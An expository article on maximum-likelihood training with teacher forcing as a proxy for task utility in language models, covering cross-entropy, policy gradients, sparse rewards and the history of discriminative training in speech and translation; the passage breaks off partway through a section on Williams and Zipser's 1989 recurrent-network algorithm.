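# Maximum-likelihood training with teacher forcing as a stand-in for the utility functions that matter in sequence models

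## What is maximum-likelihood training with teacher forcing?

Maximum-likelihood training with teacher forcing is the standard way to train a language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text. Engineers take a very large body of human-written text and adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to each word that came next in the text. "Teacher forcing" means that at every step the network receives the true preceding words rather than the words it would have generated itself.

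Few people care about those probabilities for their own sake. They want a correct translation, a useful answer or a program that runs. Training uses the probability of recorded text as a proxy for these goals because a computer can calculate and increase it. How good a proxy it is depends on exactly what it measures.

### Tokens, sequences and the chain rule

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Many systems build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which was originally a method for compressing files. A program finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often, adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the string abcababc as an example. The most common pair is ab, and renaming it d gives dcddc. The most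 common pair is then dc, and renaming it e gives ede, which has three symbols instead of the original eight. On English text, the procedure starts with roughly a hundred characters and produces a vocabulary of about ten thousand tokens, and most common words end up as a single token.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by assigning a probability to every possible next word. In a toy example with a four-word vocabulary and the prefix "So long and thanks for", the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

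An autoregressive model makes such a prediction at every position and multiplies the results. The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution p over sequences y of H tokens (the bar means "given"):

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × … = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to H.

This is an identity, so it is exact. Approximation comes from replacing the true probabilities with a network's, written q from here on. As Baptista and colleagues explain, separate parameters for each position would need too much data and storage, so the network uses the same parameters for every position and prefix length.

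Many tasks also supply an input x, so each factor becomes q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Xie (2017), in *Neural Text Generation*, listed translation, grammar correction, summarisation and dialogue as cases of this formula, each with a different x and y. Other designs exist, such as diffusion models, which produce a whole block of text by gradually removing noise from it. But *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) calls autoregressive modelling the mainstream scheme.

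### From likelihood to cross-entropy

Suppose the training data contain the French sentence "Le train est parti" with the translation "The train left", and that each English word is one token. (A real system would also predict an end-of-sentence marker, which this example omits.) The model gives probability 0.5 to "The", 0.8 to "train" after "The", and 0.25 to "left" after "The train". By the chain rule, the whole translation has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1.

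Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the parameters that give the recorded data the highest probability. If the data consist of many independent sequences, that probability is the product of many numbers like this 0.1, and it soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Practitioners therefore take the logarithm. It rises whenever the product rises, so the best parameters stay the same, and it turns the product into a sum. A minus sign then turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Dividing by M, the number of tokens in the data, gives an average and again leaves the best parameters where they were:

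loss = −(1/M) × Σ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with the sum running over all M tokens.

This is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The three tokens in the example have losses of 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386 nats. The unrounded losses add up to 2.303, which is −ln 0.1, the loss of the whole sentence, and their average is 0.768 per token. Xie sums the loss over a sentence, while Jurafsky and Martin average it per token, so a reader comparing loss figures has to check which convention applies. A token's loss is zero when the model gives it probability 1, 4.6 nats at probability 0.01, and infinite at probability zero.

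Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that maximising the sum of the token terms is mathematically equivalent to maximum likelihood over complete sequences, so scoring token by token still takes the whole text into account.

Cross-entropy also has a meaning in terms of distributions. Let p be the distribution that the recorded texts come from. As the data grow, the average loss per sequence approaches the expected value of −ln q(y) for texts y drawn from p. Adding and subtracting ln p(y) inside that expectation splits it in two:

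E[−ln q(y)] = E[−ln p(y)] + E[ln (p(y) / q(y))]

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL divergence from the data to the model

The entropy measures how unpredictable the texts are. It does not contain q, so training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Baptista and colleagues carry out this derivation, leaving the entropy as an unnamed constant, and conclude that the parameters that minimize the loss also minimize the KL divergence. They also give a practical reason for measuring the gap in this direction: the calculation needs only samples from p, which here are recorded text, and not a formula for p.

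Suppose that after "The train" half of all translators write "left" and half write "departed". The entropy at this position is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and no model can achieve a lower expected loss there. A model that gives 0.8 to "left" and 0.2 to "departed" has an expected loss of 0.916 nats. The excess of 0.223 nats is its KL divergence. Outside toy cases like this, nobody knows the entropy of the data exactly, so we can't tell from the loss alone how much a better model could reduce it.

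Baptista and colleagues show that the KL divergence between whole sequences equals a sum over positions. Each term compares the model's next-token distribution with the true one, averaged over prefixes drawn from the data distribution p. The objective therefore measures the model's accuracy after the kinds of prefixes that people wrote, which are the prefixes teacher forcing gives the model during training.

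### One step of training and one step of generation

A training step starts with the recorded pair of sentences. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, and averages this over positions. Backpropagation then computes how each parameter affects that average, and gradient descent shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the training procedure ignores the model's own guess at each position and uses the correct history to predict the next token.

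The training step raises the score of the recorded token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. At the third position of the example, "left" has probability 0.25, so its score gets an upward push of 0.75. If the model gave "departed" a probability of 0.6, its score gets a downward push of 0.6, although a reader might like that word just as well.

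Generation uses the same network with its parameters fixed. The network receives the French sentence and computes probabilities for the first English token. A program picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), and appends it to the prefix. The network then predicts again from the longer prefix, and the process repeats until the program picks the end marker. Researchers call this free running. It uses no reference translation and computes no loss. In the table, the first token drawn at random is "A".

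| Position | Training: English prefix supplied | Training: token scored | Generation: English prefix supplied | Generation: token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The (0.5) | none | A |
| 2 | The | train (0.8) | A | train |
| 3 | The train | left (0.25) | A train | left |

In free running, from the second position on, the model continues from a beginning that did not appear in this training pair. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias. The term teacher forcing goes back to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser. The method is like an exam in several parts in which the teacher marks each answer and then gives the student the correct one to use in the next part. Xie thought the name unfortunate, but it stuck. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, call the method "the implicit standard" for language models built on the transformer, the network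 design behind nearly all current ones. Pretraining on general text and later fine-tuning on worked examples use the same loss.

### Why all positions fit into one pass

A large practical advantage of teacher forcing is that no prediction has to wait for the one before it, because the recorded text is complete before training starts and every prefix is available at once. Older recurrent networks could exploit this only in part, because they carry an internal state from each token to the next and have to update it in order. A transformer has no such chain of updates. Its positions exchange information through attention, in which each position computes weights for other positions and takes in a weighted mixture of their contents.

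Unrestricted attention would give the model access to the token it is supposed to predict, since that token is in the input. The textbook chapter *Transformers* describes how to prevent this. For a text of N tokens, one matrix multiplication produces an N by N table of attention scores, in which each row holds one position's scores for every position in the text. The program sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, and softmax turns them into weights of zero. One pass through the network then yields predictions for all N positions, each based only on the text up to and including that position.

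Generation cannot work this way, because the fourth token of the prefix does not exist until the program has picked it. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) measured how much this slows training, using a transformer of about one million parameters trained on dialogues. With true prefixes, the hardware completed 47 training steps per second. When the model generated some of the prefix tokens itself, one after another, the rate fell to 0.13, about 360 times slower. The model was tiny and the hardware is now old, so the ratio does not apply to current systems, but they still have to generate tokens one after another. Fahes and colleagues describe the same problem in recent methods that train models to reason in internal vectors, where n vectors require n + 1 passes in sequence and the computer has to keep every intermediate result in memory until it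 has computed the gradient.

### What the loss scores and what people value

A utility function scores a whole output by how well it serves its intended purpose. For the French sentence, a reader who knows both languages might give 1 to an acceptable translation and 0 to any other. Rohatgi and colleagues use a general version of this score, a function r(x, y) between 0 and 1 that could stand for the coherence of a text or the correctness of a proof or a program. A model's usefulness depends on the average of this score over the outputs that the model itself produces.

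Having a bilingual reader judge every output is slow and expensive, so researchers also use task metrics, which are automatic scores meant to approximate the reader's judgment. BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries both count how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Xie wrote in 2017 that nobody could measure the quality of generated text precisely without human evaluation, and that these two metrics were rough approximations that often missed fluency and coherence. A proxy objective is a quantity that engineers optimise in place of the utility function because they can compute and improve it. Cross-entropy is a proxy objective, and so is a task metric when someone trains a model on it.

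Cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the model gives to a reference text, whereas utility depends on the text the model produces. In the earlier example, half the translators write "left" and half write "departed". Suppose one model gives 0.8 to "left" and 0.2 to "departed", while another gives 0.4 to each and the remaining 0.2 to "arrived", which is wrong. Both models have the same expected loss at this position, 0.916 nats, but the reader accepts everything the first produces there and rejects one in five translations sampled from the second. The loss penalises the first model for favouring one good wording over another as much as it penalises the second for putting probability on an error.

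The difference between training and evaluation is greater when only the final answer counts, as in a sum worked out over many lines. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) formally defines both procedures. Training compares each next-token prediction with the recorded solution, given the recorded prefix. In evaluation, the model generates from its own prefixes and only the last token is checked.

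Likelihood training needs only recorded text, and as Baptista and colleagues remark, the model never has to generate a sequence during training. If the objective includes a score for the model's own outputs, the program has to generate new sequences each time the parameters change.

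## Why not optimise the utility function directly?

The obvious way to improve a model's translations or programs would be to adjust its parameters to raise the average utility of its outputs. Four obstacles make this difficult, though not every task has all four.

For some purposes, nobody can write down the utility function. There is no formula for good prose or a helpful answer, so a program has nothing to compute. People can often recognise a good output, but judging takes time and money, and training may need millions of judgements. Other utility functions are quick to compute but give no gradient. A program can check a sum in a millisecond, but the answer consists of discrete tokens, and a tiny change in the parameters either leaves a token as it was or replaces it with another. Finally, success may be so rare that the model hardly ever produces a good output to learn from.

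| Task | Who or what judges the output | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Poem or piece of music | A reader or listener | No written rule, costly verdicts, no gradient |
| Helpful answer | The person who asked | No written rule, costly verdicts, no gradient |
| Translation | A bilingual reader, or BLEU as a rough substitute | Costly verdicts if a reader judges, no gradient in either case |
| School maths problem | A program that compares the final answer | No gradient |
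| Hard proof or long programming job | A proof checker or a set of tests | No gradient, rare success |

The missing gradient affects every row of the table because all these outputs are sampled tokens. How rarely a model succeeds depends on the model as much as on the task, since an untrained network fails even at school arithmetic. Automatic checks cover only part of what people want. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be impossible to maintain.

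### When only a listener can judge

In November 2019 the pseudonymous writer Gwern began the work described in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an attempt to optimise a language model for a utility that only a listener can judge. He had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as plain text. Gwern wanted good tunes, but a model trained this way imitates the dull tunes in its corpus as well as the good ones.

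Gwern turned to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model generates outputs, each output gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. But nobody can write a simple rule for good music, and as Gwern remarked, nobody has the patience to rate the millions of samples the method ordinarily needs. If comparing two samples takes half a minute, a million comparisons take more than 8,000 hours.

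OpenAI had released code for a workaround in which a second network learns to predict a person's choices between pairs of samples and then supplies the rewards. Gwern used it for 23 rounds of training and sampling up to January 2020, and collected about 7,400 ratings. He then compared tuned and untuned samples without knowing which was which. The tuned samples won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44% (he reports 46%). Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the result is no sign of improvement and only weak evidence of harm.

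Gwern thought the most likely cause was too few ratings, since OpenAI had needed up to 60,000 for some of its tasks. He also considered bad settings, and noticed that the second network was easy to exploit. The experiment used a single judge and a small model, so it is weak evidence about the method in general, which AI companies later used successfully for chat assistants. But it does give an idea of how many ratings the method can need, since thousands from a motivated listener were not enough to make the tunes noticeably better.

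An earlier failure in the same project came from a hand-written rule. OpenAI's code gave a fixed reward of −1 to any sample without a full stop near its beginning, as a rough way of finding the end of an English sentence. ABC notation rarely uses full stops, so every tune received −1, and training was impossible until Gwern removed the rule.

### A gradient without differentiating the utility

Suppose now that a program can compute the utility r(x, y) of any output y for an input x. Write θ for the model's parameters. The quantity to increase is the expected reward:

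J(θ) = Σ q(y | x) × r(x, y), with the sum running over all possible outputs y.

J has a gradient, because each probability q(y | x) changes smoothly with θ, but it has too many terms for any computer to add up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs of twenty tokens. A program can only sample a few outputs and score those. Each score is a plain number, and backpropagation can't pass through the random choice of a token. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a workaround for this problem.

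The derivation takes four steps.

1. The utility of a given output does not depend on θ, so only the probabilities need differentiating: ∇J = Σ r(x, y) × ∇q(y | x).
2. This sum is not yet an average over the model's outputs, because its terms lack the weight q(y | x). The derivative of a logarithm supplies it. Since ∇ ln q = ∇q / q, it follows that ∇q = q × ∇ ln q.
3. Substituting this gives ∇J = Σ q(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ ln q(y | x), which is the expected value of r(x, y) × ∇ ln q(y | x) over outputs drawn from the model. A program can estimate it from samples.
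4. By the chain rule of probability, ln q(y | x) is the sum of the token terms ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). One sampled output therefore gives the estimate r(x, y) × Σ ∇ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The program samples an output, treats it as if it were recorded text, computes the same gradient as in teacher forcing, and multiplies it by the reward. The method uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from a compiler, a proof checker or a person. Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1989 paper on teacher forcing, published this estimator in 1992 as REINFORCE. Developers now train language models with policy-gradient methods based on it.

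The estimate is right on average, but individual estimates can be far off. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and the reward is 11 for the better token and 10 for the other. The gradient of ln q with respect to the better token's score is +0.5 when the model draws that token and −0.5 when it draws the other. Multiplying by the rewards gives estimates of +5.5 and −5. Their average is the true gradient, 0.25, but each estimate is at least twenty times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign.

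Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces this scatter. The baseline must not depend on the sampled output. It leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged because the expected value of b × ∇ ln q is b × Σ ∇q, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. With b = 10.5 in the example, the better token gives 0.5 × 0.5 and the other gives (−0.5) × (−0.5), so either sample yields the exact gradient, 0.25.

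Developers often use the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt as the baseline, but this doesn't always reduce the variance of the estimate. If the better token has probability 0.8 and the rewards are 1 and 0, subtracting the average of 0.8 raises the variance from 0.0064 to 0.0576. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* offers no theoretical guarantee that its own version of the baseline lowers the variance, but in its experiments subtracting the baseline generally did, especially with few samples per prompt.

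Long outputs make the noise worse, because one reward multiplies the gradient of every token, including those that had nothing to do with the result. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess without a coach, where a player finds out that they lost but not which move lost the game. Welleck and Cho (2020) pointed out in *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling* that the variance grows with sequence length, and that practitioners therefore needed a baseline or a special sampling schedule, as well as a pretrained model to start from.

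Welleck and Cho added random changes to the model's parameters instead of sampling tokens. They generated text with each altered model and averaged the changes, giving more weight to those that improved the task score. This needs no gradient of the utility, but a random change to millions of parameters rarely improves anything. They therefore centred half of the changes on the maximum-likelihood gradient, so the method still relied on likelihood to find a useful direction. When GPT-2 continued Wikipedia articles, the method cut a measure of repetition from 0.53 to 0.05. It also cut the average continuation from 228 tokens to 23, while the human continuations averaged 108.

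### When success is too rare to find by sampling

REINFORCE with a baseline can learn from a prompt only if the sampled outputs receive different rewards. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability 0.0001 and the program samples 64 attempts. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. For about 994 out of a thousand such problems, every reward is zero, so the average is zero too and the gradient vanishes. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* notes that the gradient also vanishes when all the attempts are correct.

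Sampling more can help, but it takes a lot of compute. A 50% chance of at least one success on such a problem requires about 6,900 attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 69 million tokens for a single problem.

An untrained model gives each of its 50,000 tokens roughly the same probability, so it would produce the three tokens of "The train left" about eight times in 10¹⁵ attempts. Accepting a thousand other translations of that length would raise this only to about eight in 10¹². Reinforcement learning from here would run for years without a reward above zero.

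Teacher forcing starts from the same point, but the recorded translation is already a success, so the model doesn't have to find one. Each of its tokens has a probability of 0.00002 and a loss of 10.8 nats, and the first training step pushes that token's score up by 0.99998, close to the largest push possible. The model gets this signal at every position, and the signal is strongest when its predictions are worst.

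### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory can quantify this contrast. A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information if both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. It carries almost none when the model nearly always fails.

| Success probability | Problems with at least one success in 64 attempts | Information in one verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.6% | 0.0015 bits |
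| 0.001 | 6% | 0.011 bits |
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 1 bit |

*LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, September 2025) sketches a proof that REINFORCE is subject to this limit. Each update is the gradient of ln q, multiplied by the reward minus the baseline. The gradient depends only on the model and the sampled text, so all the update's information about which outputs are good comes from the reward minus the baseline. If that number can take only a few values, it carries only a few bits, however large the model is. Schulman and colleagues add that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, and that an algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information.

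Recorded text provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning does. Thinking Machines puts the usual loss of a language model at around one bit per token, whereas a whole attempt in reinforcement learning yields at most about one bit. An attempt of several thousand tokens therefore provides about a thousandth as much information per token as recorded text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million attempts and so received at most about 5.3 million bits. About 5.3 million tokens of ordinary text provide the same amount, and developers use vastly more text than that for pre-training.

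The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates larger gaps between pre-training and reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that pre-training provides up to 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. Reinforcement learning provides less than 0.0001 bits per token when a model writes more than 10,000 tokens per problem, as reasoning models did at the time. For tasks that take a million tokens, he estimates less than one bit per million tokens, and concludes that reinforcement learning offers around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training.

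These figures are upper limits, as Ord stresses, and a model may learn much less. Giving partial credit for unfinished work could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. The figure for text also includes its entropy, the part of the loss that no training can remove. Much of what a model does learn from text, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use.

### Do the few bits matter more?

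The AI researcher Beren Millidge builds on this last point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He accepts the count of bits but disputes the conclusion that reinforcement learning must be inefficient, because models often improve markedly within as few as ten training steps. He argues that the few bits in a reward all concern the task, whereas most of the bits in a text concern wording that doesn't affect success. He also points out that training a model by likelihood on its own successful attempts tends to work less well than policy gradients, even though it supplies a signal at every token. Millidge calls the argument speculative. It also assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want, which is rarely true outside tasks with a definite answer.

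Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained only 13 added numbers that altered its weights in fixed directions. On a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while likelihood training on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, the results were 95% and 84%. Their explanation, which resembles Millidge's, is that a worked solution doesn't show which tokens matter, so the model has to learn all of them, whereas rewards over repeated samples single out the features that go with success.

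The size of the gain is uncertain, however. Another table by Morris and colleagues uses a starting accuracy of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, which would make the gain less than four points. They also mention that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training. The effect was clearer on harder problems, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model.

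Measurements of processor time don't show a thousandfold or millionfold gap either. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers, who used 17,920 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. The company estimates that likelihood training on about two million worked solutions would have taken about as much processor time and brought a similar improvement. This estimate is rough because it extends a trend measured on 400,000 solutions.

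Feedback at every token did make a large difference in the same comparison. The Qwen developers had a stronger model grade each token of the weaker model's own attempts, and the weaker model reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours, a tenth of the time that sparse feedback took. This supports the view that sparse feedback slows training, although here the slowdown was a factor of ten. The method works only where a stronger model already exists.

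Researchers also disagree about how quickly results improve with more reinforcement learning. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much of this training to match the gain from letting a finished model use 100 times as much computation to write longer answers. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, objects that the estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, and that algorithms have probably improved since. In one study of smaller training runs, a newer algorithm gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as an older one did. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as a rough description of OpenAI's first reasoning models, not of reinforcement learning in general.

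### A matter of degree

Both sides agree that reinforcement learning has to start from a capable model. Thinking Machines observes that a model which never earns a reward learns nothing. Millidge thinks that reinforcement learning can make only small, precise changes to a model that can already do most of the task, and that it could not teach a model a language from scratch.

Whether a utility function can be optimised directly depends partly on the model. If likelihood training raises the success probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the share of problems that give any signal rises from 0.6% to 47%, and each verdict carries more than fifty times as much information, even though the utility function and the program that computes it haven't changed. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which they train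 the model by maximum likelihood on examples resembling the later tasks until it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to start.

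## How did likelihood become the standard objective?

Telephone engineers were among the first to measure how predictable text is, because predictable text takes fewer binary digits to transmit. If the sender and the receiver share a model q, a good code uses about −log₂ q(y) binary digits for a text y, so the average message length is about the model's cross-entropy in bits. For someone who wants short messages, cross-entropy is the utility function. It became a proxy when people began to use the same predictions to recognise speech and translate.

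### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each wrong guess, the person was told the correct letter, so every guess was based on the true preceding text, as every prediction is under teacher forcing. In one passage of 129 characters, including spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables.

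In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. An identical guesser could reconstruct the text from these numbers alone, so they carry the same information as the text. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right in all other cases. If these odds hold at every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. But the guesser would get the same results if 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were coin tosses between two letters, and the entropy would be 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon proved that the true entropy lies between two such extremes, which can be calculated from how often each number of guesses occurs.

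When the person knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right in 80 out of 100 trials, and the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Letter frequencies alone give about 4 bits. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error. He had proved the lower limit only for an ideal guesser, but he became convinced from rough calculations that it held for people too.

### Perplexity and word errors

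Text prediction gained a second use in the 1970s, when researchers at IBM began to build speech recognisers from two models. An acoustic model gives the probability of a recording A if the speaker said the words W, and a language model gives the probability of W. The recogniser looks for the words with the highest product p(A | W) × p(W).

The language model was usually an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous n − 1 words. Its maximum-likelihood parameters are easy to compute because they are ratios of counts. If "the train" occurs 200 times in the data and "left" follows it 30 times, the estimate is 30/200, or 0.15. Engineers then shift a little probability to combinations that never occurred, because the loss would be infinite if one of them appeared in new text. By 1992, an n-gram model with n = 3, built from 583 million words, had reached 1.75 bits per character on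 a standard collection of English text. Shannon's figures are not directly comparable, because his alphabet had only 27 symbols.

The IBM group reported the quality of a language model as perplexity, the exponential of its cross-entropy in nats. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Users of a speech recogniser care instead about the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Perplexity was convenient because the group could measure it without running the recogniser.

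A language model with lower perplexity can lead to more recognition errors, because a recogniser uses the language model only to choose between words that sound alike. Suppose the speaker said "left" and the sound fits "lift" equally well. A language model that gives 0.25 to "left" and 0.3 to "lift" has a perplexity of 4 at this word, but the recogniser chooses "lift". With a model that gives 0.1 to "left" and 0.001 to "lift", the perplexity is 10 and the recogniser gets the word right.

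### Speech researchers train for fewer errors

Engineers also trained the acoustic model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to give the recorded sounds a high probability given the correct words. Statistical theory supports this choice under certain conditions, including that the model is of the right type. The acoustic models of the time were hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state jumps at random from one sound to the next, and human speech does not work like that. The models were therefore misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters could reproduce the data distribution exactly. As a result, the parameters that best fit the sounds did not necessarily give the fewest errors.

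The acoustic model might give a recording of "left" a probability of 0.02 given the word "left" and 0.03 given "lift". If both words are equally common, "left" has a 40% chance of being the right answer. The words share three of their four sounds, so training on "left" also changes the model of "lift". If the two probabilities rise to 0.04 and 0.08, the likelihood of the recording given "left" doubles, but the chance of "left" falls to 33%.

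Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986), in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, replaced the objective with one that takes competing words into account. With a fixed language model, it amounts to maximising

ln p(W | A) = ln [ p(A | W) × p(W) / Σ p(A | W′) × p(W′) ], with the sum running over all possible word sequences W′.

Training can now raise the objective only by making the correct words more probable relative to their rivals. The change from 40% to 33% in the example would lower it. The objective is still a log-likelihood, but of the words given the sound instead of the sound given the words. A modern translation or speech model computes q(y | x) directly, and its softmax ensures that raising one token's probability at any position lowers the total probability of the others. Ordinary likelihood training therefore now includes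 a method that began as an alternative to maximum likelihood.

Povey and Woodland (2002), in *Minimum Phone Error and I-smoothing for Improved Discriminative Training*, then brought the error count itself into the objective, using a smoothed version of the phone error rate (a phone is a single speech sound). Their objective averages the accuracy of the possible transcripts, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. This is the expected reward J from the policy-gradient derivation, with phone accuracy as the reward. A recogniser can store the plausible transcripts of a recording as a compact graph, so a program can compute the average over the graph and obtain a gradient without sampling noise. Povey and Woodland tested the method on up to 265 hours of telephone conversations. They still used statistics from maximum-likelihood training to keep the new estimates stable.

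The method also worked with millions of parameters. In *fMPE*, Povey, Kingsbury and colleagues (2005) applied the phone-error objective to the features that a recogniser extracts from sound. They trained about as many parameters as the acoustic model contained and reported that the method resisted over-training. Speech researchers had therefore shown before the era of neural language models that a large system could learn from something close to its error rate, if a program could list the plausible outputs.

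### Och's line search

Translation followed a similar course. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, who had both worked on the mutual-information method at IBM, wrote *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993) with two colleagues. Its models learned from pairs of English and French sentences. The data did not mark which French word corresponded to which English word, so training alternated between estimating these links and using them to re-estimate the word-translation probabilities. Each round raised the likelihood of the sentence pairs or left it unchanged.

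Later systems rated each candidate translation by a weighted sum of scores, typically around a dozen, such as its log-probability under a language model, its log-probability under a translation model, and its length. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (2003), Franz Josef Och chose the weights that optimized an automatic metric such as BLEU, the word-overlap score described earlier.

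BLEU has no useful gradient with respect to the weights, because it changes only when another candidate overtakes the highest-scoring one. Och therefore computed exactly where these jumps occur. If only one weight γ varies, each candidate's score is a straight line in γ, and two such lines cross at most once.

Take "Le train est parti" again, and let γ be the weight of the language model. Suppose the system has three candidates:

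- "The train is left" scores −1 − 6γ.
- "The train left" scores −3 − 4γ.
- "The train" scores −6 − 3γ.

The first two lines cross at γ = 1, and the last two cross at γ = 3.

| Language-model weight γ | Highest-scoring candidate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | The train is left | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | The train left | 0 |
| above 3 | The train | 1 |

The system translates word for word when the weight γ is low, and tends to produce short outputs when γ is high, because every extra word lowers the probability. If a second sentence is translated correctly for γ between 2 and 5, both sentences are correct between 2 and 3, and the program can pick 2.5.

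*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) describes the general procedure. For each sentence, the program finds the values of γ at which the best candidate changes. It merges these values for all sentences, goes through them in order while updating the metric, and chooses the interval with the best metric value. It then moves on to another weight. After several rounds, the system translates the sentences again with the new weights, adds any new candidates to the lists, and repeats the search. The procedure works with BLEU because BLEU depends on counts of matching word sequences, which the program can adjust whenever a candidate changes.

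The search is exact along each line, but only for the candidates on the list. Chung and Galley (2012) pointed out in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation* that such a list includes only some of the translations the system could produce. With the new weights, the system may prefer a bad translation that was not on the list. They instead ran the full translation system inside the search, which made the error rate exact.

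Earlier work had already reported that tuning for quality produced better translations than tuning for likelihood, and *Minimum Error Training of Log-Linear Translation Models* (Cettolo and Federico, 2004) proposed a more direct procedure. The choice of metric also mattered. Human judges tended to prefer systems tuned to BLEU over systems tuned to a metric that counts edits, even though the edit metric agreed well with human judgement when used to grade translations.

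Och's method does not extend to a neural network with millions of parameters, for three reasons. First, it searches along one direction at a time. If each search takes a second, one round takes twelve seconds for a dozen weights but 116 days for ten million. Second, it needs each output's score to be a straight line as a function of each parameter. In a neural network with several layers, the score is a curve, and two curves can cross many times at points that no simple formula gives. Third, a tuning set of a few thousand sentences contains too little information to determine millions of parameters, so the search would overfit to those sentences.

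Translation researchers therefore used likelihood training, much of it simple counting, to set the millions of probabilities inside the language and translation models, and used the metric to set the dozen weights that combined those models.

### What Williams and Zipser wanted

The other half of today's method, supplying the true prefix, came from work that had little to do with translation. In *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, Williams and Zipser (1989) studied small networks whose units feed back into one another and run continuously, for tasks such as producing a sine wave or responding to an input that arrived some time ago. Their algorithm updates the weights while the network runs, so the data do not have to come in sequences with a beginning and an end.

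As a result, it needed a lot of memory and computation. A network of n fully connected units needs about n³ auxiliary numbers and n⁴ calculations at every time step. For 100 units, that is a million numbers and about 100 million calculations.

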